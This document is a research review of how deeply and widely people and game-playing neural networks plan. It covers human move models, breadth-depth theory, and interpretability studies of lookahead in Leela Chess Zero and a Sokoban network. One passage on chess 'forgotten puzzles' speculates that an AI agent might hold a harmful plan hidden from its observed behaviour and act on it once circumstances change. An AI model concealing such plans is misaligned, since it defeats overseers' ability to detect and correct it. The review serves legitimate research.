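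Collins and colleagues compared this one-step model with an "Expert Gamer" based on van Opheusden's model, which searches to a depth of about five. They had 302 people play each other at games they had never played before, one round of each, plus tic-tac-toe. Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model gave the moves people chose a probability about 1.7 times as high, on geometric average, as the Expert Gamer did. It was the best of three models, including one that moved at random, in 37 of 41 games. Later in a game, deeper models did about as well, perhaps because fewer legal moves were left, which made looking ahead easier.

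The two models differ in more than depth because the Expert Gamer also evaluates the whole board, and that model used the same settings for everyone. The comparison shows that a one-step model describes beginners better than one particular deep model, but it does not estimate how deep each beginner looked. A separate experiment isolates depth better. Before playing each game, 238 people judged how likely it was to end in a win or a draw. When the researchers made the one-step model search deeper and changed nothing else, it matched these judgments less well.

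"Flat" in this work describes the search behind each move, though the simulations can be long. The model that best matched people's judgments simulated about six games to the end, choosing each move with one step of lookahead and so comparing few branches along the way.

The two studies probably differ partly because people begin with one step and learn to search deeper, but some of the gap must come from the models. In van Opheusden's model, players already search around five plies deep in their first session, which included only half an hour of play, and gain about one more ply over the next four sessions. If learning explained the whole gap, players would have gained four plies in half an hour and then one over several hours, which would be a strange learning curve.

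The amount of search in van Opheusden's model supports this suspicion. Collins and colleagues set the Expert Gamer to 636 extensions per move, which they give as the average in the fits to van Opheusden's data. Brain recordings described by Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that people's slower, step-by-step simulation takes about 800 milliseconds per state, so 636 extensions would take more than eight minutes. Faster sequences of brain activity have gaps of 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and even at 40 milliseconds the search would take 25 seconds. The comparison is rough because these recordings come from other tasks, but people are unlikely to carry out anything like the model's full search.

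### Other ways to make the same move

Planning can't be observed directly, and quite different processes can lead to the same choice. In the two-step task, for example, researchers long interpreted some patterns of choice as signs of planning and others as signs of habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe later work suggesting that a sophisticated form of learning from past rewards can produce the apparent signs of planning, and that planning with a mistaken understanding of the task can look like habit.

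An estimate of depth would mean something different under several rival models. In a plan-until-habit model, a person searches a few steps and then relies on past experience to judge what lies beyond, so good habits can make up for a shallow search. A person might also break a problem into subgoals. A plan to build a threat on the left and then another on the right has two steps, but may take six plies to carry out.

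The successor representation is a stored prediction of which states tend to follow from the present one, and how often. A player who has learned such predictions can judge a move in a single step by combining them with the values of those later states. The choice then reflects consequences far in the future, although the player has not searched through the steps in between.

Van Opheusden and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their method. Players may learn patterns that the model doesn't contain, and this knowledge might then raise the model's estimate of depth even if the players search no deeper. The team could distinguish depth from the weights of the patterns already in the model, and the main result held when they added a set of three-piece patterns. They accept that they can't rule out an effect from every other pattern.

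One way to find out what a model lacks is to train a neural network to predict people's moves and look for positions where the network predicts better than the model. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers have used this approach to give the four-in-a-row model an opening bias and to change how it makes endgame decisions. Such changes improve the model's predictions, but a network can predict a move well without showing how the player chose it.

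### Why breadth is harder to recover

A player makes only one move in each position, and the board doesn't show which others they considered and rejected. A player who compared two moves may well choose the same one as a player who compared ten.

In van Opheusden's model, breadth is the number of moves that survive pruning, which may be one if a move is far better than the rest or a dozen if none stands out. The team reports no figure for breadth, and pruning is not among the three components they found essential. One of the 22 alternative models instead kept a fixed number of the best moves at each point, and it still estimated that stronger players search deeper, so the main finding about depth doesn't require knowing how many options people keep.

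The method also has trouble separating an option that a player rejected from one that never came to mind. In the main model, a player misses a winning square by overlooking a pattern. In another alternative model, the player skips squares at random, so the winning move never becomes a candidate. In most of the example positions where the main model could explain a player's move only by assuming oversights, the player had not looked at the better square, which fits either model. The difference matters for judging which plans a search can reach, as the experiments on familiar chess solutions showed.

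## When does it pay to search deep, and when wide?

A planner with a limited budget usually does best to follow one or two options at each step as far ahead as it can, if rewards come along the way and its model of the world is accurate. Considering more options at each step works better when good options are rare and the budget is small, when later rewards count for little, or when the choice has only one step. Chance events and errors in the planner's model reduce the value of looking far ahead.

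### Six samples to spend

The trade-off between breadth and depth is also called the breadth-depth dilemma. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, gave it a precise form. Their planner faces a tree with endless levels and endless options at every node. It can examine C nodes, and it has to pick them all before it learns anything about any of them. With probability p, a node turns out to be good and is worth +1. Otherwise it is bad and is worth −p/(1 − p), which makes the average node worth exactly 0. The planner then takes the path with the highest total among those it examined. If it examines b options at every node it reaches, down to depth d, it needs this many samples:

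C = b + b² + … + bᵈ

Six samples are enough to show the trade-off. A planner can use them to check six options one step ahead, or two options at each of two steps (2 + 4). Suppose half of all nodes are good, and that a good node is worth 1 and a bad node −1. The wide search fails only if all six nodes are bad, which has probability 1/64, so its expected value is 63/64 − 1/64 ≈ 0.97.

The two-step search is easiest to work out from the bottom. Below each first node, the better of the two continuations is worth +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4. Adding the first node's own +1 or −1 gives each branch a total of +2 with probability 3/8, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/8. The better of the two branches is worth +2 with probability 1 − (5/8)² = 39/64, −2 with probability 1/64 and 0 otherwise, so its average value is 1.19. The deeper search does better because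 its second step adds a second reward.

| How the planner spends six samples | Value if half of all nodes are good | Value if one node in 100 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Six options, one step | 0.97 | 0.049 |
| Two options at each of two steps | 1.19 | 0.039 |
| One option at each of six steps | 0 | 0 |

The single long line is worth nothing because it leaves the planner no choice. When good nodes are rare, the wide search is worth more. Both searches find a good node about 6% of the time, but a two-step path usually includes an extra bad node. This advantage depends on the rule that the planner must follow a path it has examined. If it could instead choose an unexamined option, worth 0 on average, both searches would be worth about 0.059.

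Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote repeated the calculation for many budgets and values of p. Examining two options per node was best in almost all cases. Examining more was best mostly when fewer than one node in ten was good or the budget was below ten samples. A planner that always examined two options lost at most about 40% of the achievable value, while one that always examined 20 lost at least that much over large parts of the range.

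Even two options per node makes a tree very wide after a few levels, so the model also lets the planner vary the number of options it examines at different levels. With a large sample budget, the best plan was to examine two options at the first step and then follow each in a single unbranching line, a pattern called deep imagination. For example, if half of all nodes are good, 1,022 samples cover nine levels with two options at every node, which is worth about 7.2. Using the same samples on two straight lines of 511 steps is worth about 12.8. The two methods do equally well at about 126 samples, and below that it is better to keep branching.

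### Where depth loses its advantage

Searching deep is less useful to a planner that gives little weight to later rewards. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that searching wide became the better strategy when the discount factor fell below about 0.9. A discount factor of γ gives a planner an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so with a factor of 0.5, almost nothing beyond the second step matters.

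The model's design also favours depth, as Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote acknowledge, because a longer path collects more rewards. In chess only the result counts, and examining a longer line gives better information about the result without adding anything to it. The advice to examine two options per step therefore doesn't carry over directly to chess, or to any task scored only at the end. The model also doesn't let the planner react to what it finds. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote expect that a planner with feedback would search somewhat more broadly, though still mostly in depth.

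Breadth matters more when a choice has only one step. Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, studied a planner that tests some options and then picks one. Each option has an unknown chance of success. "Depth" in their work means testing the same option repeatedly, not looking further ahead. If all chances of success are equally likely beforehand, testing M options L times each leads to a choice with this expected chance of success:

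1 − [1ᴹ + 2ᴹ + … + (L + 1)ᴹ] / [(L + 1)ᴹ × (L + 2)]

With four tests, testing four options once each is best. It gives 0.65, compared with 0.61 for testing two options twice each. With 100 tests, testing ten options ten times each gives 0.87, while testing 100 options once each gives only 0.67, about the same as testing two options 50 times each. Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that a planner with fewer than about five to ten tests should use each test on a different option. Beyond that, the best number of options grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so 100 times as many tests justify about ten times as many options.

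In the tree, by contrast, the best number of options per step stays near two however large the budget is. Extra samples in a tree can reveal further rewards, whereas in a one-step choice they can only help the planner find and recognise a good option.

People seem to handle the one-step dilemma well. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and Moreno-Bote (2022) gave participants coins to spend on sampling apricots from different suppliers before a final purchase. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* describes experimental evidence that people come close to the optimal pattern, adjusting their breadth to their budget and to how common good options are.

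### What is one more step worth?

A planner that learns as it searches does not have to fix its breadth and depth in advance. After each step, it can work out whether another would be worth the time. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, define the value of a further step as follows:

value of a further step = expected value of the best plan after the step − value of the best plan now

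The planner calculates this value for every line it could extend. It extends the line with the highest value if that value exceeds the reward it gives up by spending time on the step, and otherwise it stops and acts. Sezener and colleagues calculate the reward given up as the time the step takes multiplied by the reward the planner usually earns per unit of time.

Suppose the wedding guest values the train at 10 and the car at 8. If she thought further about parking, she would learn that the car was worth either 11 or 5, with equal probability. Half the time she would switch to the car and gain 1, so the extra thought is worth 0.5 on average. If she could only learn that the car was worth 9 or 7, the extra thought would be worth nothing, because she would take the train either way. Looking further into a plan is useful when the result could change the choice, so it may be better to examine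 an uncertain alternative than the current favourite.

Other experiments have tested how well people do this by making each step of lookahead visible. Participants guided a cartoon spider along paths with hidden gains and losses, and could click on a future location and wait three seconds to see what it held. On average they earned 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. When the largest gains and losses lay at the ends of the paths, participants tended to follow one path down before trying another, but when these lay at the beginning, they compared the first steps of several paths.

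People can therefore come close to the optimum, at least in small problems with plenty of practice. But the display kept every revealed value in view, so participants did not have to hold a search tree in memory as a chess player does. Larger problems may also be hard for reasons other than depth. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people solved route puzzles that required one to eight steps of planning. Their success depended on the number of steps and, separately, on the puzzle's level. Higher levels had larger maps and more targets.

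### Search a little, then trust a stored value

In the plan-until-habit model mentioned earlier, a value learned from past experience stands in for whatever lies beyond the search. According to Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, a planner that looks k steps ahead values a first action at:

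r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × (stored value of what follows)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards the planner foresees, and γ is the discount factor. With k = 0 the planner acts purely from habit, and with a very large k it relies entirely on search.

Keramati and colleagues designed a three-stage task to test whether people plan this way. A first choice usually led to one of two middle states, but 30% of the time to the other. A second choice led, with the same odds, to one of four final states. Only one final state held a reward, and the reward moved every few rounds. Suppose a player wins after the first choice has its usual result and the second has its unusual one. Someone who plans all the way aims for the winning final state, which means changing the first choice. Someone who plans one step and then relies on habit aims for the middle state that led to the win, and so repeats the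 first choice.

Two groups of 15 people played about 400 rounds each, one with two seconds for each choice and the other with 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning with plan-until-habit, and the hurried group relied more on plan-until-habit. The experiment shows that people shorten their search under time pressure, though the groups were small. It doesn't show how deep people can search, because the task allowed at most two steps of planning.

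The experiment also shows why the stored value matters. The middle stage gave no rewards, so a person who looked one step ahead and ignored everything beyond would have had no reason to prefer either first choice. Participants did have preferences, because the middle states had acquired values from the rewards that followed them.

A good evaluation function lets a shallow search take distant consequences into account. If the stored values were exactly right, looking one step ahead would lead to the same choices as searching the whole tree, because the value of each next state would already include everything that came after it. So a planner that searches only two steps ahead is not necessarily myopic. But stored values reflect the past, so when the world changes, a planner that relies on them will keep acting on consequences that no longer follow.

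Experience can also make search shallower. In the model of Sezener and colleagues, searching further helps because the planner then relies less on unreliable stored values. With a discount factor of 0.9, the variance that the stored value adds to the estimate falls to 66% of its original size after two steps (0.9⁴) and 53% after three (0.9⁶). If practice has already made the stored value reliable, searching deeper gains less. This fits Saariluoma's finding that the strongest chess players searched less than those just below them, though the finding doesn't show that reliable stored values were the reason.

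Better stored values also direct the search. Sezener and colleagues simulated a planner in the middle of a grid with a goal in one corner. With no experience, it searched almost equally in all directions. After it had sampled ten random walks from each square, it searched more towards the goal.

### Faulty models and chance

In the model behind deep imagination, examining a node reveals its true expected reward. Real planners predict the future from an imperfect model of the world, and their errors build up. If a planner predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it will get 10 steps in a row right about 60% of the time, and 50 steps about 8%.

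Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a planner with a faulty model can do better by looking less far ahead, even if computing time is free. They separated the discount factor used to judge the planner's success, γₑ, from a smaller one, γ, that it uses when planning. If the planner has estimated how the world works from n observations of each action in each state, its loss compared with perfect planning is, with high probability, no more than:

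R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √[log(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. N is the number of policies, or complete rules for acting, that could be optimal at that horizon. Looking further ahead shrinks the first term, which is the error from neglecting later rewards, but increases the second, which is the error from planning with an inaccurate model. More data reduces only the second term, so a planner that knows its environment better can usefully look further ahead.

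The second term grows partly because N does. If only immediate rewards matter, just one policy can be best (barring ties), whatever the planner believes about what its actions lead to. In a world with ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and with a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be best. The planner then has many more chances to overfit, which means choosing a policy that looks good only because of errors in its data.

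Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size. They judged success with a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. When the planner had 5 to 50 short recordings to learn from, the best discount factor for planning averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. These small random worlds have no long chains of cause and effect to exploit, so the exact figures are weak evidence about other settings.

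A second test gave a program an accurate simulator but limited how many futures it could simulate before each move. An intermediate depth worked best at every limit, and the best depth increased as the limit rose from 5,000 to 100,000 simulations. Too few simulations make a planner's estimates of the future poor, much as too little data does.

A planner's model may also be more accurate in some situations than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that estimates how much error would build up around each state and sets the planning horizon accordingly. The method learned more efficiently than those it was compared with. Such a system has no single planning depth, so its measured depth in familiar situations could be a misleading guide to its depth in unfamiliar ones.

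Even a planner with a perfect model of the world can't predict how chance events will turn out. Chance adds branches to the search tree, and much of the search goes into futures that never happen. People respond by planning less. *Human planning in stochastic environments* tested three kinds of randomness, which it calls reliability, volatility and controllability. With each kind, people made their first choice faster as randomness increased. The model that best explained their choices planned as if the world were certain, rather than weighing outcomes by their probability, and its estimated planning depth fell steadily as randomness rose. Faster choices could have other causes, such as giving up on a difficult problem, but the depth estimates also suggest that people planned less.

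### What people prune

Large losses often make people stop exploring a branch. In an experiment by Huys and colleagues (2012), described by Sezener and colleagues, participants planned between two and eight moves through six states. Each move brought a known gain or loss, and three of the twelve moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the condition. Some of these large-loss moves led to a gain of 140. A player who accepts a loss of 70 to reach that gain ends up 70 points ahead, while one who accepts a loss of 140 breaks even.

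People pruned more when the loss was too large for later gains to offset, so their pruning was partly adaptive. But they were less likely to find the best sequence if it contained a large loss, even when they had only two moves to plan and four sequences to compare.

Huys and colleagues explained this pruning as a reflex, in which a large loss automatically stops further thought. Sezener and colleagues argue instead that people prune because a plan with a large loss is unlikely to turn out to be the best one, so looking further along it isn't worth the effort. Their simulated planner also pruned more as losses grew, but it found the best two-move sequence more often than people did. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may search less than they are able to, though a reflex could also explain the mismatch.

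People prune unlikely outcomes too. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) had 57 younger and 50 older adults steer a spaceship between planets that added or used up fuel. On each of three turns, players could either move to the next planet, which always worked, or try to jump to a more distant one. A jump reached its target 90% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, and otherwise landed on one of the target's two neighbours. Each turn therefore had four possible results, which makes 64 possible sequences over three turns, or eight if the player ignores missed jumps.

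Sass and colleagues compared models of the players' choices and found that people ignored the less likely landings and planned fewer than three steps ahead. Older adults reduced their planning depth more. Sass and colleagues call the pruning highly efficient for this task. It discards much more in the second condition, where three jumps in a row all reach their targets 12.5% of the time, than in the first, where they do so 73% of the time. But players could choose again after each landing, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction. *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments* links people's planning depth to how burdensome they expect such replanning to be.

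Pruning after losses makes a planner miss plans that get worse before they get better, such as the chess sacrifices that worried Shannon. Pruning unlikely outcomes makes it miss rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 20 points and a 10% chance of losing 500. On average it loses 32 points, but a planner that ignores the less likely outcome will value it at +20 and may well choose it. Pruning after losses can therefore keep a planner from finding a harmful plan that starts with losses. Pruning unlikely outcomes can lead it to choose a harmful plan because it never examined the harm.

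## What lookahead has been found inside networks trained on games?

Some neural networks that play games compute future moves internally and use them to choose the next move, although nobody programmed them to search. Researchers have good evidence of lookahead to the third ply in hard chess puzzles, weaker evidence for the fifth and seventh, and signs that a network can follow two alternative lines of play at once. A network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, forms plans more than ten steps long, and researchers can describe how it extends and prunes them. But a network can also compute the right line and then play a different move.

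The lookahead found in these networks is latent planning, which takes place in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Latent planning is easier to find in networks trained on games than in language models. Games have fixed rules and a computer can calculate the best sequence of moves, so researchers know which future moves to look for. They can also copy, delete or change part of the network's computation to see whether the chosen move changes, which they can't do with a human player.

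### A chess program with its search switched off

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy network alone. This network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability. It has 15 layers and computes its answer in a single pass, so it can't spend longer on a harder position. Even so, a bot using only a network of this kind has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

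Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models, but it processes the 64 squares of a chessboard instead of a sequence of words. Every square has its own activations in each layer. Each layer also has 24 components called attention heads, which pass information between squares.

In one test puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who looks only two plies ahead sees a lost knight. If the network looks further, its activations should contain some information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move.

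Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They dropped puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve these. They also dropped puzzles that Leela got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which line to look for. Finally, they dropped puzzles in which the opponent's reply was not obvious, which left 22,500. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

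### Traces of the third ply

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find where Leela keeps the information it needs. They made a copy of each position with a small change, such as an added pawn, that made Leela stop choosing the best move but barely affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original position again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the best move became much less likely, that square had held information Leela needed.

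Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

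The important square also changes from layer to layer. It is the altered square in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6, where the knight moves next, in the last layers. Information about the later move therefore seems to reach the square of the earlier move partway through the network.

Ablation helped to show how it gets there. Ablating part of a network means removing it, usually by setting it to zero, to see what changes. When the team patched the attention heads one at a time, the 12th head in layer 12 mattered far more than any other. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pairing of squares, and one of them controls how much information passes from h4 to g6. Setting the corresponding weight to zero in each puzzle lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. This had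 a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together.

Backup has to work in this direction, but nobody knows whether the head carries a value or some other information about the later move.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In lines longer than three plies, they blocked the information that the heads for the relevant piece carried away from the third-ply square. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

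The team also trained a probe, a small separate classifier that reads one fact from a network's activations. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe identified the square where the third ply lands with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so it was not solving the puzzles by itself. A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The patching and ablation results are therefore better evidence that the third ply affects Leela's choice of move.

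### The fifth and seventh plies

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines. Patching the square of the fifth ply affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle, strongly in some and hardly at all in others. Patching the square of the seventh ply had a small effect. Probes were less accurate for later plies, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the network's limit, but the lines were all exactly seven plies long, so the test could not detect lookahead beyond that.

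The strength of these traces depends on the pattern of moves and captures in the line. A future move had the strongest effect when the opponent had just captured the piece the player moved on the previous turn, as happens before the rook's move to h4. It had the weakest effect when it captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The head that carries information from h4 to g6 also carries it from the fifth and seventh plies in lines with a suitable pattern. This head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more in other lines.

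These results fit two accounts of what the network has learned. It may have a general way of following a line of play, since it handles the same kind of exchange at several depths. Or it may have stored tactical patterns together with the moves that follow, much like the chunks in Chase and Simon's theory. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

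Minimax depends on the opponent's best reply, but patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect in either study. Cruz could still decode those moves from the activations with probes. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Two lines at once

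Jenner and colleagues followed one line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. To test this, Cruz needed positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and assigned high probability to the next two plies on both lines. The first and third plies of the two lines had to land on four different squares, because otherwise patching a square could affect both lines. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 met these and other conditions.

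When the network was undecided between moves A and B, patching the square where B would land made A more likely, as expected. Patching the square where the player's next move after B would land often had the same effect, so the move two plies after B seems to affect whether the network plays A.

This is evidence that the network looks ahead along two lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that makes B less likely tends to make A more likely. The effects were also smaller than in the puzzles with one line, and each of Cruz's four groups had between 36 and 111 puzzles.

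Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used a method that doesn't require knowing the future moves. They trained substitute components to imitate each layer of a newer Leela network. Many of the features these substitutes use respond to something a chess player would recognise, such as an opposing knight or the squares a rook defends. The team removed one feature at a time and recorded how the probability of a particular move changed. They call the features that mattered most, together with their effects on one another, the move's reasoning pathway.

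They then compared the pathways of the network's top two moves. Path overlap is the number of features in both pathways divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the average overlap between the 100 most influential features for each move, and roughly how many of those 100 the two moves share.

| Positions compared | Path overlap | Shared features, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 7.05% | 13 |
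| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | 3 |
| Two moves about equally likely | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features picked at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Path cohesion measures how much removing an earlier feature changes later features in the same pathway, and path coupling measures the effect on features in the other pathway. When the network clearly preferred one move, average cohesion was 67.1% and average coupling was 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about competing moves in parallel.

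The measures show that the network computes its support for different moves mostly separately. But a pathway can consist of features that describe only the present position, so low overlap between pathways doesn't mean that the network has computed what would happen after either move. Some of the separation also comes from the network's design, which scores each move using only its start and end squares. Because the team compared only the top two moves, we can't use its results to count the network's candidate moves.

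The method gives better evidence of lookahead in individual positions. When Lin and colleagues applied it to the knight sacrifice, they found features for a rook attack on h4 and traced information from them back to g6. This result supports Jenner's account of the puzzle, using a different method and a different network.

### Finding the right line and playing another

Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which White can checkmate in one move with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture. When the team removed the feature that registers White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the low original probability to the network putting too much weight on defence.

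Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this kind of failure is common in the network Jenner's team had studied. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's final output step directly to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In one puzzle, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours checks, layer 12 favours a quiet rook move, and only the final output favours the winning knight sacrifice. Playing strength rises from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 2268 at the end, with more than two-thirds of the gain in the last three layers.

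In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the winning move appears in a middle layer and then disappears. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

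Sandmann and colleagues tested whether lookahead fails in the forgotten puzzles by repeating the patching, ablation and probing experiments on them. The square of the third ply again had an unusually large effect, as did the single attention weight that leads from it to the first move. Probes identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The patching and ablation effects were somewhat smaller, which the team attributes to the correct move having a lower probability in these puzzles and so less room to fall. The mechanism clearly still operates in these puzzles, though the lower probe accuracy means that lookahead may be slightly weaker.

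Sandmann and colleagues propose that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. Earlier layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while later ones give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, they used steering, adding a chosen pattern to the network's activations as it ran. When they made the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved.

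This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Many of these puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so a bolder network would do better on them. Some of the 71.7% may come from this general boldness rather than from recovering solutions that caution had suppressed.

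Leela learns its policy by imitating the results of its external search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, its results would have trained the network to put 93.1% of its probability on the correct move, so the training doesn't explain the errors in any simple way. The network's own estimate of the chance of winning was also higher after the correct move than after the chosen one in 97% of cases. Cautious play presumably works well in ordinary games, and the network carries it over to rare positions where it's a mistake.

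On the forgotten puzzles, the network fails at the last of the four stages between search and harm. It proposes the winning move and follows it to later plies, but does not choose it. An AI agent could likewise find a harmful plan but not act on it because of some other learned preference. Its behaviour would then give no sign of the plan, and the agent could act on it if a change in circumstances weakened that preference. Nobody has shown this for harmful plans, but Sandmann and colleagues raise a similar concern about hidden capabilities that may surface in unfamiliar situations.

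### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a separate model of how the game works. Unlike Leela's policy network, it is recurrent, meaning it feeds its own activations back into itself. It runs through its three layers three times before each step and keeps its activations from one step to the next.

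Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probe used only the 32 activations belonging to that square in one layer. When the team drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The arrows also show how a plan develops. Some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until they meet, and the network extends several at once. In one level, the first plan pushes a box down a short corridor, where it would block the player's way to another box. The network replaces this plan with a longer route that works within a few rounds of computation. The decoded plans became more accurate when the team forced the player to stand still for the first five steps. The network also formed routes when the team removed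 the player from the board, which suggests that it has a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets.

To show that the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' patterns to the activations to favour the long route. Depending on the layer, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts when the player had to walk it, and in 56% to 81% when the player had to push a box along it. Adding random patterns of similar strength worked in at most 34% of attempts.

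Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed another network of the same design and could read its plans without a probe. The network's activations form 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Fifty-nine of the channels hold planned routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%.

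The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time and favour going straight over turning. When a route runs into a wall, it produces a negative number there. The same weights then spread that negative number back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative grow. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, and the network kept a route that went straight through the wall. This is pruning in the sense used for human planners, except that it is triggered by an obstacle rather than a large loss.

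If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. When the team cut the connections between two of these channels, both routes stayed active.

The way the network searches also affects which plan it chooses. Training encouraged short routes by deducting a small amount of reward for each step, but the numbers in the channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter route because that one tends to connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. The description fits, though the only goal they found is getting boxes onto targets.

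### What the numbers can and can't tell us

These experiments show that networks can learn to look ahead, but they don't measure how far any network typically looks. The main chess results come from 22,500 puzzles out of 900,000 (2.5%), chosen because they seemed to require lookahead. The network may look less far ahead in ordinary positions, or not at all, so a depth measured only in hard positions would be misleading, as it would be for human players.

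Jenner and colleagues looked for a trace of the rook on h4 because they already knew that the rook would go there. If the network had also followed three other lines and rejected them, the experiment would probably have missed them. Chess players who think aloud mention at least some of the lines they reject, and these make up much of the breadth that psychologists count. Testing for every possible line is impractical, because a board has only 64 squares and many lines would land on the same ones. The 609 puzzles therefore show a breadth of at least two in some positions, and no experiment has set an upper limit on breadth.

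The network's measured depth also depends on how strong a trace must be to count. It is three plies if the trace has to be strong in most puzzles, five if it only has to be clear in some, and seven if a probe only has to do slightly better than on a random network. Patching one square at a time can miss information that the network spreads over several squares, so its real depth could be greater.

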